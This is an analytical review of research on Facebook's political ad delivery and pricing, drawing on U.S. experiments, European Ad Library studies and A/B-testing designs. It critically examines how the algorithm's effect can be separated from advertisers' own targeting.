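Facebook didn't dispute the measurements. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told The Washington Post that nobody should be surprised when ads about a presidential candidate reach people in that candidate's party. He said that ads should be relevant to the people who see them, and that campaigns can always reach the audiences they want with "the right targeting, objective, and spend".

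Taken literally, this is compatible with the experiment. The Sanders ad reached nearly 18,000 conservatives and would presumably have reached more with a larger budget. But Ali and colleagues had already chosen the targeting and objective that a campaign would use to reach conservatives, so they could only have changed the spending. A real campaign can't easily work out how much extra it is paying, because Facebook doesn't tell it what its opponent paid to reach the same people.

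The appeal to relevance is also open to question. Laura Edelson, a New York University researcher who wasn't involved in the study, argued in NYU Tandon's *Facebook's ad tools subsidize partisanship, research shows* that ads from both sides of a ballot measure are equally relevant to someone who has to vote on it, although the voter probably prefers one side. Facebook's formula can't easily separate relevance from preference, since it measures relevance largely by predicting how people will respond. Alan Mislove, who co-wrote the study, told Northeastern that when Facebook optimises for relevance it is also optimising for its own profit margin. He said this sorting may suit an ad that asks supporters for money but is a problem for one meant to change minds.

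Facebook had already defended its auction in 2018, when people were arguing over what Trump and Hillary Clinton had paid for ads in 2016. AdExchanger reported a tweet by the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth, who said that an auction sets the price of each impression, so "by definition this pricing cannot be discriminatory". Facebook's auction does apply one rule to everybody, but under that rule two equal bids for the same person can get different results.

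Bosworth also said that good creative moved the price by only about 10% in either direction. A 10% advantage for one ad and a 10% disadvantage for another would produce a ratio of about 1.2, less than the 1.4 that Ali and colleagues measured with identical ads. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Bosworth may have meant only the quality part of the formula.

The Markup's *Facebook Charged Biden a Higher Price Than Trump for Campaign Ads* (2020) estimated prices for every known Biden and Trump ad bought between July 1 and October 13. In July and August, Biden paid an average of $34.34 per thousand views for ads aimed mainly at swing states, while Trump paid $16.55. The gap disappeared in September, and in October Biden paid slightly less than Trump.

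Unlike the 2019 experiment, these were real campaigns with long histories, but their targeting was hidden and could easily account for the difference. One Biden ad cost about $2.30 per thousand views among Minnesotans, and an identical ad a week later cost $129 per thousand among Floridians. Osborne told The Markup that all ads "compete fairly in the same auction", but didn't answer when asked whether Facebook had checked its relevance algorithms for bias.

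### Tests with real parties in Europe

The closest follow-up experiments come from Europe, where researchers persuaded parties to run test ads from their official accounts. For *The Cost of Reach*, published in December 2024, three Dutch parties ran 135 identical ads on Facebook and Instagram before the municipal elections of March 2022. The parties were GroenLinks (greens), the PvdA (social democrats) and the VVD, the centre-right party of Mark Rutte, who was then prime minister. Each party aimed five copies of the ad at each of nine audiences. Before the test, the researchers registered their prediction that a party would pay less to reach audiences for whom its ads were more relevant.

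The results didn't always match that prediction. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Votta, 2024), a set of slides on the experiment, reports that people interested in the environment cost more to reach than people who weren't, and that interest in politics or the economy made no significant difference. Higher-educated people were cheaper to reach than lower-educated people. The clearest difference between the parties was that the PvdA paid about 9% to 11% less per thousand users than the others.

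The five copies make it possible to check whether this is due to chance, which is difficult with the American results. Among higher-educated users, each copy of the PvdA's ad reached between 12,632 and 13,138 people, while each copy from GroenLinks and the VVD reached between 11,260 and 11,938. Every PvdA copy therefore reached more of these users than any copy from the other two parties, and copies of the same party's ad differed by only 4% or 5%. This suggests the total reach of an ad is fairly steady from run to run, though the political make-up of its audience could vary more.

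A larger test followed during the 2024 European Parliament election. For *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms*, Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues had 30 parties in eight countries run 630 identical ads urging people to vote. Each ad had a budget of €1 a day for a week. Within a country, parties paid up to 27% more or less than one another for the same ad, but the average difference was 4%. The average difference between countries was 56%.

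Votta and colleagues found only a weak link between price and how well a party's voters matched the people its ads reached. They measured that match by age and gender, which only roughly predict how somebody votes, so they could have missed a stronger political effect. Accounts that had spent more on ads tended to pay higher prices, so an advertiser's history may affect its prices, but the American experiment did not settle this.

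In each European study, every party ran the same ad, which tested whether Facebook treats advertisers differently. Ali and colleagues kept the advertiser the same and changed the ad, so neither European study directly replicates theirs. The European price gaps were mostly much smaller than the American ones. This may be because an ad's content matters more than the name of the party that paid for it, or because Sanders and Trump divide people more sharply than a general appeal to vote does, whoever sends it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having several parties each run both partisan and neutral ads, but Meta no longer carries political ads in the European Union, so they would have to run the experiment elsewhere.

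## What the records of European election ads show

The largest of the experiments by Ali, Votta and their colleagues used 630 ads. The Ad Library holds far more, all bought by parties to win votes. For each ad, it lists the text, the dates, the approximate cost and number of impressions, and the age and gender of the people who saw it, but not their political views. Researchers who use the archive have therefore studied whether some parties' ads reach more men or more young people than others, and whether some parties get more impressions for their money.

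*Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) examined 81,549 ads from the six main parties in the 2021 German federal election. The ads cost about €9.8 million and produced over 1.1 billion impressions. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) examined over 110,000 ads from 25 countries before the June 2024 European Parliament election. Meta no longer carries political ads in the European Union, so there may be no comparable records of later elections.

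### Targeted and actual audiences in Germany

The German study combined the Ad Library with a second Meta dataset, in which approved researchers can see the settings each advertiser chose. For each party, Bär and colleagues calculated how impressions and targeting were each spread across six age groups, giving more weight to ads that cost more. They then measured the gap between the two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. This treats each distribution as a row of piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one row into the other, counted as the share of earth moved times the number of years of age it moves.

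Suppose a party targets people aged 20, 30, 40 and 50 in equal numbers, but the ad mostly reaches the younger ones.

| | Age 20 | Age 30 | Age 40 | Age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Actual | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Targeted, running total | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Actual, running total | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Gap between running totals | 15% | 20% | 15% | 0% |

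Each gap lasts for the ten years until the next age, so the distance is 10 × (0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 5 years. In general, with U and V as the running totals of the two distributions, the formula is:

distance = ∫ |U(x) − V(x)| dx

Here the average age also falls by 5 years, from 35 to 30. But if the actual shares were 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, the average would still be 35 and the distance would be 3 years. The measure reflects bunching in the middle as well as shifts in age, and it doesn't indicate the direction of a shift.

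The German distances ranged from 4.6 years for the centre-left SPD to 6.4 for the Greens. Five parties reached younger people than they had targeted. The exception, the far-right AfD, generally reached older people than it had targeted, although its ads also missed some of the oldest users. Its distance was 4.9 years, close to the 4.7 of the socialist Left party, whose audience was younger than its target.

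The gender gaps differed more between parties. AfD ads reached 12.9% more men than the party had targeted. Green ads reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men, and the Greens were the only party whose ads reached more women than intended. These figures are probably percentage points, because they are about the same size as the Wasserstein distances, which were 13.4 for the AfD and 6.6 for the Greens. With only two groups, that distance is the gap in their shares.

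| Party | Gender distance |
|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 13.4 |
| Union (centre right) | 8.0 |
| FDP (liberal, pro-market) | 7.8 |
| Greens | 6.6 |
| SPD (centre left) | 3.3 |
| Left | 2.4 |

Each of these figures is hard to judge without knowing more about the baseline. Bär and colleagues don't explain how they turned a setting such as "all adults" into shares for each group. If they split it equally, even an ad that Meta showed to its users at random wouldn't match the targeted shares, because Meta's users aren't spread evenly across the age groups. That could explain why five parties reached younger audiences than they targeted, especially if many of their ads ran on Instagram.

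Differences between parties are better evidence, because the AfD and the Greens used the same two networks and missed their targets in opposite directions. But the baseline includes only the age and gender settings, and 72.3% of the ads also used other targeting. Parties selected people by interests, behaviour and employer, including police officers and employees of Ford's German subsidiary. An ad for police officers would probably reach more men than women even if the algorithm did not use gender. The German gaps therefore combine delivery skew with the effects of the parties' own targeting, so Bär and colleagues go too far when they attribute the gaps to the algorithm.

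### Men and women in the 2024 European election

For the 2024 election, Bär, Corso and colleagues collected ads that 453 parties and 968 candidates ran between March 9 and June 9. They left out France and Portugal, which ban political advertising shortly before an election. They sorted the parties using the PopuList, a database in which academics and journalists classify European parties as populist, far-right or far-left.

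Men made up 54.1% of the people who saw the ads. Populist ads had a more male audience than other parties' ads in 16 of the 22 countries where populists advertised. The gap was widest in Germany, Sweden and Finland. In Estonia, Cyprus and Slovakia, populist ads leaned towards women. The paper gives a figure for each country, such as 21.3% for Germany, but describes it in one place as men minus women and in another as the difference from non-populist ads. The ranking of countries is therefore more useful than the sizes of the gaps.

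Populist parties might simply have asked for more men. The team therefore ran a regression on 110,468 ads with no gender setting, so that a party's explicit choice of men or women couldn't produce the result:

excess male share = α + β × populist + controls + country effect + error

The excess male share is the percentage of viewers who are men minus the percentage who are women. "Populist" is 1 for an ad from a populist party and 0 for any other, so β is the average difference in excess male share between populist ads and other ads, holding the controls constant. The estimate was 6.2 percentage points.

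A 6.2-point increase in the gap between the male and female shares of an audience is only a 3.1-point increase in the male share, because each man who replaces a woman raises one share and lowers the other. For example, if the audience goes from 53% men and 47% women for a non-populist ad to 56.1% men and 43.9% women for a populist one, the gap grows from 6 points to 12.2. The abstract nevertheless reports a "6 percentage point higher male share", which is about twice the actual increase. Of every 1,000 people who see a populist ad, about 31 more are men than the model would predict for a similar ad from another party.

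One of the paper's checks supports the halving. When the team replaced the excess with the plain male share, the estimate shrank from 7.0 points to 3.5 for far-right parties and from −7.4 to −3.9 for far-left parties. The estimate for populists should also have halved, but the appendix still lists it as 6.2, probably by mistake.

The result is also less precise than the main text suggests. A party's ads resemble one another and often go to similar people, so 110,000 ads from a few hundred parties carry much less information than 110,000 unrelated ads. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which allows the errors for one party's ads to be correlated. Bär, Corso and colleagues say they did this and report a standard error of 0.2 points. But several closely related models in the appendix have standard errors of 1.7 to 2.1 points, and a slightly different set of controls shouldn't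 change the standard error tenfold. If the larger errors are correct, the excess is still statistically significant, but it lies between about 2 and 10 points, or 1 to 5 points in the male share.

### What the controls leave open

The controls cover the ages the advertiser chose, how many political ads were running in the country, the weekday, how long the ad ran, whether it appeared on Facebook, Instagram or both, and whether it came from a candidate or a party. The team also ran each image or video through a vision model, which turns pictures into lists of numbers, and used 213 numbers that summarised most of the variation. They classified the text much more crudely, as positive, neutral or negative, so a positive ad about border control and a positive ad about childcare count as having the same text.

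The populist estimate stayed positive in every check, though its size changed.

| Version of the model | Populist estimate (points of excess male share) |
|---|---|
| Main model | 6.2 |
| National share of male users instead of country effects | 5.3 |
| Last two months of the campaign | 6.3 |
| Last month of the campaign | 5.8 |
| Populist ads matched with similar ads from other parties | 4.6 |
| Age targeting but no picture controls | 8.5 |
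| Picture controls but no age targeting | 5.5 |
| Neither | 7.8 |

Dropping the picture controls raises the estimate from 6.2 to 8.5, which suggests that some of the skew is related to the kind of pictures populists use. The higher figure better suits the question Ali and colleagues asked, whether an ad's content changes its audience, because controlling for pictures removes part of that effect. The lower figure better suits a claim about the parties themselves, but it still includes the effect of anything in the text that the three labels miss.

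In Sweden, the audience for far-right ads was 71% men, and the audience for far-left ads was 56% women. In Finland, the figures were 61% men and 57% women. This contrast is harder to explain away than the result for populists as a whole, because a general tendency to show political ads to men couldn't produce both skews. The audiences lean towards the people who already tend to support each side, as we would expect from Facebook's formula if men respond more to far-right ads and women more to far-left ones.

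Another model was used to separate the effects of populism and ideology. Populism and far-right ideology each made audiences more male but, oddly, their combined effect was 18.9 points smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Many far-right parties in Europe are also populist, so the model had little data on parties that were only one or the other, and it would be unwise to read much into this number.

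Unlike the German study, the 2024 study had no data on whether parties targeted ads by interest or with uploaded lists. A party whose members are mostly men can reach mostly men by uploading its membership list, without selecting a gender. Bär, Corso and colleagues accept that their data can't establish that the algorithm caused the skew, although they conclude elsewhere that ad delivery shapes what voters see "beyond advertisers' explicit intent".

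### Similar patterns in other records

Capozzi, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2023), in *The Thin Ideology of Populist Advertising on Facebook*, found a similar gender pattern in about 45,000 ads for the 2019 European Parliament election in Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. The odds that a viewer was male were 50% higher for populist parties than for the rest and 79% higher for far-right parties, but only 9% higher for far-left ones. Poland was the exception, with populist ads reaching more women. The team had no targeting data, so they could compare each party's audience only with those of other parties.

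Switzerland is outside the EU and votes on national questions about four times a year. *The direct democracy paradox* (Capozzi, 2025) analysed 34,559 ads that ran there between 2021 and September 2025. The odds that a viewer was male were 36% higher for ads from the right-wing populist SVP than for other advertisers' ads, while Green and Social Democratic ads skewed towards women. The skew varied by language region. The Social Democrats reached a balanced audience in French-speaking areas but a clearly female one in Italian-speaking Ticino.

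Capozzi also trained a model to predict which party had run an ad from the age and gender of its viewers alone. Given one SVP ad and one ad from another party, the model gave the SVP ad the higher score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Capozzi describes such differences as parties "targeting" older men or young women, but acknowledges that the data can't separate a campaign's choices from Meta's.

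Audiences also differ by issue. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) reports that ads about affordable housing went disproportionately to younger people in Florida, and ads about abortion to older people. The paper does not treat these differences as evidence of what advertisers intended.

Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues (2022), in *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising*, tried to fill in the missing targeting data by comparing two archives. For the 2020 American election, Google published the audience each advertiser requested but not who saw the ad, and Facebook did the reverse. The team found 35 image and 72 video designs that the Biden or Trump campaign had run on both platforms, and assumed that each campaign had targeted the same people on both.

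Biden's videos, which had no gender restriction on Google, reached a Facebook audience that was on average 45% men and 53% women, close to the make-up of Facebook's American users. The split varied a lot between ads, with a standard deviation of 12 points. For Trump's image ads with no age restriction on Google, 21% of the Facebook audience was aged 45 to 54, a group the researchers put at only 7% of users. They attributed the difference to the algorithm, but the evidence for this is weak. The 7% looks low for a ten-year age group on a network with many middle-aged users, and Trump's campaign may well have chosen different ages on Facebook.

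Google's archive alone can't reveal delivery skew because it doesn't describe the people who saw the ads. TikTok bans political ads, so it has no comparable records. Bär, Corso and colleagues leave TikTok, YouTube and X to future research.

### What a euro bought in Germany

The German study is best known for its claim about prices. Bär, Pierri and colleagues divided each ad's impressions by its cost and averaged the results. The average ad got 127 impressions per euro. AfD ads got 203, FDP ads 182 and Green ads 36. At those rates, a thousand impressions would cost about €5 for the AfD and €28 for the Greens. They conclude in the abstract that the algorithm favours ads from populists.

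The ranking depends on how impressions per euro are averaged. Suppose a party buys a €10 ad that gets 4,000 impressions and a €990 ad that gets 99,000. The ads get 400 and 100 impressions per euro, an average of 250, but the party gets 103,000 impressions for €1,000 in total, or 103 per euro. Averaging ad by ad gives the €10 ad as much weight as the €990 ad. Readers can instead divide total impressions by total spending, using the totals in the study's supplement.

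| Party | Ads | Spending | Impressions per euro, from totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDP | 10,327 | €1.37 million | 233 |
| Left | 2,257 | €0.39 million | 192 |
| AfD | 2,487 | €0.58 million | 151 |
| Union | 15,349 | €2.34 million | 128 |
| SPD | 12,525 | €1.53 million | 111 |
| Greens | 38,604 | €3.61 million | 57 |

The AfD falls from first place to third, behind a liberal party and a socialist one but still ahead of the Union, the SPD and the Greens. The claim that it got the most for its money holds only for the average ad.

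The Greens come last either way, though rounding may exaggerate their disadvantage. Meta publishes costs and impressions only as ranges, and Bär and colleagues used the middle of each range. For example, an ad that cost €8 and was shown 900 times got about 113 impressions per euro. If the published ranges are €0 to €99 and 0 to 999 impressions, the midpoints are about €50 and 500 impressions, or 10 per euro. The Greens ran nearly half of all the ads, at an average of about €93 each, so many of them were probably in the lowest range. Their true costs aren't public, so nobody outside Meta and the party can correct the figure.

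Prices can also differ for ordinary reasons. Bär and colleagues suggest that Green voters, who have above-average incomes, may be more expensive to reach, and that the AfD's inflammatory topics attract attention. In a regression that held tone, timing, platform and candidate pages constant, the AfD still got 21 more impressions per euro than the FDP and 149 more than the Greens. But this model left out targeting. In a separate analysis, excluding about 18 more categories of people was associated with 68 fewer impressions per euro. Parties that used exclusions differently would have paid different prices even if the algorithm had treated them alike.

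### Predicting what each ad should have reached

To account for several factors at once, Bär and colleagues used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on 80% of the ads to predict impressions per euro from the targeting settings, the ages and genders chosen, and characteristics of the ad. They then compared its predictions for the other 20% with the actual results. They reasoned that if a party's ads consistently got more impressions per euro than predicted, the delivery algorithm may be giving that party an advantage.

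FDP ads got 12.8 more impressions per euro than predicted (10% of the overall average), and AfD ads got 2.8 more (2%). AfD ads had 77 more impressions per euro than the average ad. Targeting and ad characteristics may therefore explain nearly all of the AfD's lead, with the algorithm giving its ads a small boost.

Neither conclusion follows, because the researchers list the publishing party among the model's inputs. Suppose the algorithm gave every AfD ad 77 extra impressions per euro solely because of its party. The model would include those 77 impressions in its predictions for AfD ads, so comparing predictions with actual results would not reveal the favouritism. In an ordinary linear regression with an indicator for each party, the average error for each party is exactly zero on the data used for fitting. A random forest may leave a nonzero average error for a party, but that error doesn't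 measure the party's advantage.

The AfD's 2.8 could easily be due to chance as well. The model's typical error was 124 impressions per euro, almost as large as the actual average. With about 500 AfD ads in the 20% sample, an error of that size gives the party's average a standard error of about 5.5. The researchers repeated the exercise ten times, which could at best reduce that to about 2.5. The FDP's 12.8 is too large to dismiss in the same way, but the FDP isn't a populist party. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the gap as "particularly wide for the far-right AfD".

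The researchers repeated the test with a different type of model and with Facebook and Instagram ads separately, and the AfD's ads did better than predicted each time. These checks don't solve the problem if the models still included the party as an input. Leaving the party out would be more informative, although the remaining gap would then reflect every unrecorded difference between the parties' campaigns, such as the objectives they chose.

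The model explained 40% of the variation in impressions per euro. Bär and colleagues take this as evidence that Meta publishes too little for outsiders to understand delivery, which seems right. But the other 60% includes rounding errors and advertisers' unpublished choices as well as the algorithm's effects.

### Whether populists pay less elsewhere

If the algorithm favoured populists in general, they should get more impressions for their money in other elections too. Published totals allow a rough comparison.

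| Election or period | Populist parties, impressions per unit of currency | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament 2019, five countries | 208 | 83 |
| Germany 2021 (AfD against the other five) | 151 | 116 |
| Switzerland 2021–2025 (SVP against the other five main parties) | 129 | 129 |
| European Parliament 2024, 25 countries | about 260 | about 320 |

The first row gives weaker support than it appears to. Capozzi and colleagues found that parties on the PopuList, a group that included eurosceptic and far-left parties as well as populists, had 21% of the spending but 40% of the impressions. But prices differ between countries, so a group that spends more of its money where ads are cheap will appear to pay less for the same ads. Within individual countries, these parties paid less in Germany and Spain, but there was no difference in Italy, Poland or most of the British comparisons,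 and British eurosceptics paid more. The German result is also based on only 20 ads from the AfD.

By 2024, the overall advantage had reversed. Populists had 25% of the spending and 21% of the impressions, or about a fifth fewer impressions per euro than other parties. Like the 2019 total, this one combines countries where ads are cheap with countries where they are expensive, so it doesn't show that the algorithm had begun to disadvantage populists. But it is difficult to reconcile with a consistent advantage for populists.

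In Switzerland, the SVP did exactly as well as the other main parties combined. The Swiss Greens got 158 impressions per franc, the most of any party, although the German Greens had got the fewest. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) reports that the populist United Australia Party paid the most per impression of any major party, A$42.20 (presumably per thousand impressions), while the Australian Greens paid less.

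In the American records, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues found that Trump paid more per impression than Biden on Facebook but less on Google, after allowing for viewers' age, gender and state. Their data covered September to early November 2020, so the Facebook result is compatible with The Markup's finding that Biden paid more than Trump in the summer and slightly less by October.

These results don't support the claim that Meta's system generally gives populists cheaper ads. The experiments with identical ads (*The Cost of Reach* and the later test by Votta and colleagues) found mostly small price gaps between parties in the same country, which suggests that the system doesn't generally favor particular parties on price. In the German records, the FDP got four times as many impressions per euro as the Greens. A gap that large probably has more to do with the ads' content, targeting and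 chosen objectives than with which party ran them.

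## Separating the algorithm's effect from the advertiser's choices

The European records don't show how much of each party's skew came from the algorithm and how much from the party's own choices. To estimate the algorithm's effect, a researcher has to know what else can skew an audience and find a comparison in which those factors stay the same.

### What can tilt an audience

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) sorts the causes of skew into four groups: the advertiser's targeting, the advertiser's objective, the platform's optimisation, and outside factors such as who is online. The table divides these groups further, using the example of a political party whose ad reached mostly men.

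| Possible cause | How it could produce a mostly male audience |
|---|---|
| Targeting | The party selects men, or an interest that more men have |
| Uploaded list | Most of the party's members are men |
| Objective | The party asks for clicks, and men click more on this ad |
| Placement | The ad runs mainly in an app that more men use |
| Budget | The money runs out after the cheapest people, who happen to be men |
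| Timing | The ad runs at hours when men use the app more |
| Who is online | Men on the list open the app more often than women do |
| Wording and images | A phrase or photograph appeals to men |
| Rival bidders | Shops bid more for women, so the party wins more auctions for men |
| User reactions | Men who see the ad early like it, and Meta raises its predictions for other men |
| The platform's predictions | Meta's models expect men to respond before anyone has seen the ad |

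Some skews in delivery arise without any prediction about the ad. In a field test by Lambrecht and Tucker, more men than women saw a science-careers ad meant for both. Sehgal and Svirsky, in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, attribute this to men being cheaper to reach.

No study design holds everything fixed, and each one leaves something different free to vary.

| Design | What stays the same | What varies |
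|---|---|---|
| Records of real campaigns (Bär, Corso and colleagues) | The gender setting, with statistical controls for ages, dates, network and pictures | Lists, interests, objective, budget, most of the wording, and the party |
| One ad from several parties (Votta and colleagues) | The ad and its budget | The party's account and history |
| Different ads from one account (Ali and colleagues) | Targeting, lists, objective, budget, timing and rival bidders | Wording, images, linked page, and people's reactions to them |
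| Ads that look identical (Ali and colleagues) | All of that, plus wording, images and (apart from chance) reactions | The linked page that Facebook's software reads |
| One campaign with two bidding strategies (Corpus and Koenecke) | The ads and every other setting | Whether Google pursues clicks or conversions, meaning completed actions |

Placement is missing from the rows for Ali and colleagues because their draft doesn't mention restricting where the ads appeared. Automatic placement may therefore have caused some of the skew. This would still be delivery skew, since the platform would have chosen the placement, but a campaign could reduce it by choosing the placement itself.

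### Two routes to the same audience

Suppose a party uploads a list that matches 10,000 accounts. The party doesn't target by gender, and its ad reaches 2,000 people, 60% of whom are men. Here are three ways this could happen.

| | Men on the list | Women on the list | Men reached | Women reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list is mostly male | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 (20%) | 800 (20%) |
| Delivery favours men | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,200 (24%) | 800 (16%) |
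| The list is very male and delivery favours women | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 (17%) | 800 (27%) |

The arithmetic behind all three is:

men reached ÷ women reached = (men targeted ÷ women targeted) × (men's rate ÷ women's rate)

The "rate" is the share of each group on the list that saw the ad. The left side is 1.5 in all three cases. With the mostly male list, the right side is 1.5 × 1, and delivery isn't skewed relative to the targeted audience. With the balanced list, it is 1 × 1.5, and delivery is skewed 10 percentage points towards men. With the very male list, it is about 2.33 × 0.64, and delivery is skewed 10 percentage points towards women.

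The Ad Library would give the same entry for all three ads. A regression can't distinguish them either, however many ads it includes, if parties whose lists have a higher share of men also tend to write ads that men prefer. Even with the list, a researcher would need a neutral comparison ad to separate the effect of the ad's content from differences in who was online.

### When both contribute

Better data would show which of those three cases had occurred, but another problem would remain however good the data were. Suppose the party writes an ad that appeals to men, Meta's system predicts that it will, and the ad goes to an audience that is 60% men, drawn from a list balanced by gender. The table compares this example with a neutral ad and with a hypothetical system that picks people at random.

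| Share of men in the audience | Random delivery | Meta's delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ad | 50% | 50% |
| Ad that appeals to men | 50% | 60% |

Changing the ad while keeping Meta's delivery moves the audience by 10 points, which is the effect of the content given the algorithm. Changing the delivery while keeping the ad that appeals to men also moves it by 10 points, which is the effect of the algorithm given the content. Either change removes the whole skew, so the two effects add up to 20 points even though the audience moved by only 10. We therefore can't sensibly attribute one percentage of the skew to the algorithm and the rest to the party.

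Ali and colleagues changed the ad and left Facebook's system as it was, so they measured the effect of the content given the algorithm. Facebook's critics mostly want to know the effect of the algorithm given the content. Measuring that requires a comparison with random delivery, which no outsider can buy. The size of the effect would also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. If Meta dropped its predictions and sold each showing to the highest bidder, the ad's audience could still lean towards men because shops pay more to reach women.

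The nearest substitute is to run ads through another company's algorithm as well. In a 2021 study, Imana and colleagues advertised pairs of jobs on Facebook and LinkedIn. The jobs in each pair had similar requirements but different workforces, such as delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where most are women. Because the requirements were similar, qualifications couldn't explain a difference between the audiences. The researchers found a gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. The comparison is loose because the two networks also have different users, but it suggests that selling ads by auction doesn't inevitably produce this kind of skew.

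When Meta changes its products, it also changes which decisions the advertiser makes and which the platform makes. With a "lookalike" audience, the advertiser supplies a list of people and Facebook finds others who resemble them, which is partly targeting and partly prediction. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) argues that removing detailed targeting options shifts power over the distribution of political ads from advertisers to the platform, and that Facebook encourages advertisers to use its automated tools instead. A party that can no longer select men might also choose a picture that it expects the algorithm to show to men. The records would then show no targeting by gender, even though the ad had reached men as the party intended.

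The advertiser and the platform also both shape the campaign objective. Imana and colleagues note that the advertiser asks for clicks, perhaps without realising how this affects the audience, and the platform decides how to find those clicks. They consider responsibility for the resulting skew open to dispute.

### Switching one tool on and off

Advertisers can turn off some of the tools that act on Meta's predictions, though not the predictions themselves. Sehgal and Svirsky turned off the tool that divides one budget among several ads. They promoted wedding photographers on Instagram with 24 pictures in six sets. Each set had two similar photographs, one showing lighter skin and one showing darker skin, and each photograph appeared both in full and cropped so that skin filled more of the frame.

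With the tool off, Facebook spent $124.52 on the lighter-skinned pictures and $124.40 on the darker-skinned ones. With it on, Facebook spent $159.43 on the lighter-skinned pictures, or 64% of the total, and $89.70 on the darker-skinned ones. Both runs used the same pictures, so this is a rare estimate of the effect of one part of the algorithm with the content held constant.

The tool seems to have magnified a small difference. In the main experiment, where every ad had the same budget, the lighter-skinned pictures got 3,880 likes and the darker-skinned ones 3,650, a 6% advantage. Once the tool was on, the lighter-skinned pictures had a 78% advantage in spending. Sehgal and Svirsky were puzzled that the tool also favoured the full photographs, which a smaller share of viewers liked. This result may be explained by the full photographs being cheaper to show, as they got slightly more likes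 than the cropped ones for the same money (3,841 against 3,689).

The size of the budget shift is uncertain. Sehgal and Svirsky hadn't registered this comparison in advance and call it exploratory. They also used a chi-squared test that treated each dollar spent as an independent observation, so counting in cents would have made the test statistic a hundred times larger. With only six sets of pictures, a few ads that did well early could have drawn much of the money.

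Turning off budget sharing and giving each ad an equal budget evened out how much Facebook spent on each ad, but the audiences were still skewed. In the main experiment, men made up 15% of the people who saw the full photographs of lighter-skinned models and 60% of those who saw the cropped versions. For darker-skinned models, the figures were 19% and 47%. A political campaign that turned off budget sharing would keep money from shifting away from its less popular ads, but it could still miss half the voters it wanted to reach.

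Sehgal and Svirsky accidentally came closer to switching off the rest of Facebook's optimisation. When they ran 1,200 ads at once, 24 in each state, Facebook warned that it couldn't optimise so many properly. The share of viewers who liked an ad fell from 22% to 12%, and cropping still helped pictures of people with lighter skin more. This suggests that viewers' own preferences contributed to the gap in likes, though nobody outside Facebook knows which parts of the system had stopped working.

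### Divergent delivery and the Detroit test

Marketers face the same problem when they want to know which of two ads works better. An A/B test randomly assigns which ad each user is eligible to see, but the algorithm still chooses who in each group sees it. The people who see one ad may therefore differ from those who see the other, even though the two groups are comparable.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, define divergent delivery with two imaginary types of user, Poets and Quants, and two ads, Words and Numbers. The measure is an odds ratio:

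ρ = (Poets ÷ Quants among people who see Words) / (Poets ÷ Quants among people who see Numbers)

If ρ is 1, both ads reach audiences with the same partisan mix. ρ is about 3.5 for the Sanders and Trump ads in North Carolina, whose audiences were 69% and 39% Democratic.

Divergence measures how much two ads' audiences differ from each other, whereas skew measures how much one ad's audience differs from the targeted audience. If two ads aimed at a list that is half men both reach audiences that are 70% men, each has a skew of 20 percentage points, but ρ is 1. Braun and Schwartz would call these audiences balanced, because they match each other, but unrepresentative of the list.

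Researchers found divergence in a real-world test in the summer of 2018, while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff. They ran 14 ads to Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. Twelve were job ads that combined three careers with different slogans and styles of appeal, and the other two promoted local charities. Over three weeks the ads reached 96,150 people, 50.2% of them women.

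| Ads | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Domestic violence officer (mostly women pictured) | 52.2% |
| Data analyst (woman pictured) | 49.7% |
| Patrol officer (man in the foreground) | 47.4% |
| Charity against truancy (children in a classroom) | 57.0% |
| Police sports charity (male coaches) | 50.8% |

The pattern follows gender stereotypes, but the differences are small, with a ρ of only about 1.2 between the domestic violence ads and the patrol ads. Braun and Schwartz also treat every viewer as independent in their significance tests, which overstates the certainty, as it does for the Sanders and Trump ads. They worry more that the algorithm may sort people much more sharply by interests and habits that Meta doesn't report.

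Hidden sorting can reverse a test's result. In one of Braun and Schwartz's invented examples, the ad called Words works better than the other for everybody. The effects below are extra responses per 100 people who see the ad.

| Ad | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Quants in the audience | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The Numbers ad appears to win because the algorithm showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more to both ads. A campaign that tested two messages this way could put the weaker one on television. In *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used these A/B testing tools and found that most were wrongly described as randomised experiments. Auditors of ad delivery want to measure this sorting,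 but it biases the results of a study of persuasion.

### Meta's own measurements

Burtch and colleagues used Meta's internal data to check traits that outsiders can't see. Besides age, gender and similar facts, they had 72 numbers that Meta's ad models use to summarise each user. For each trait they calculated a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For a trait that about half of people have, such as being male, a standardised difference of 0.2 means a gap of 10 percentage points, for example 55% against 45%.

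In a Lift test, Meta withholds a campaign from a random group of users. The auction runs as usual for that group, but if the campaign's ad wins, Meta removes it and shows the runner-up. Only 0.16% of the differences in 3,204 Lift tests exceeded 0.2, compared with 22% in A/B tests.

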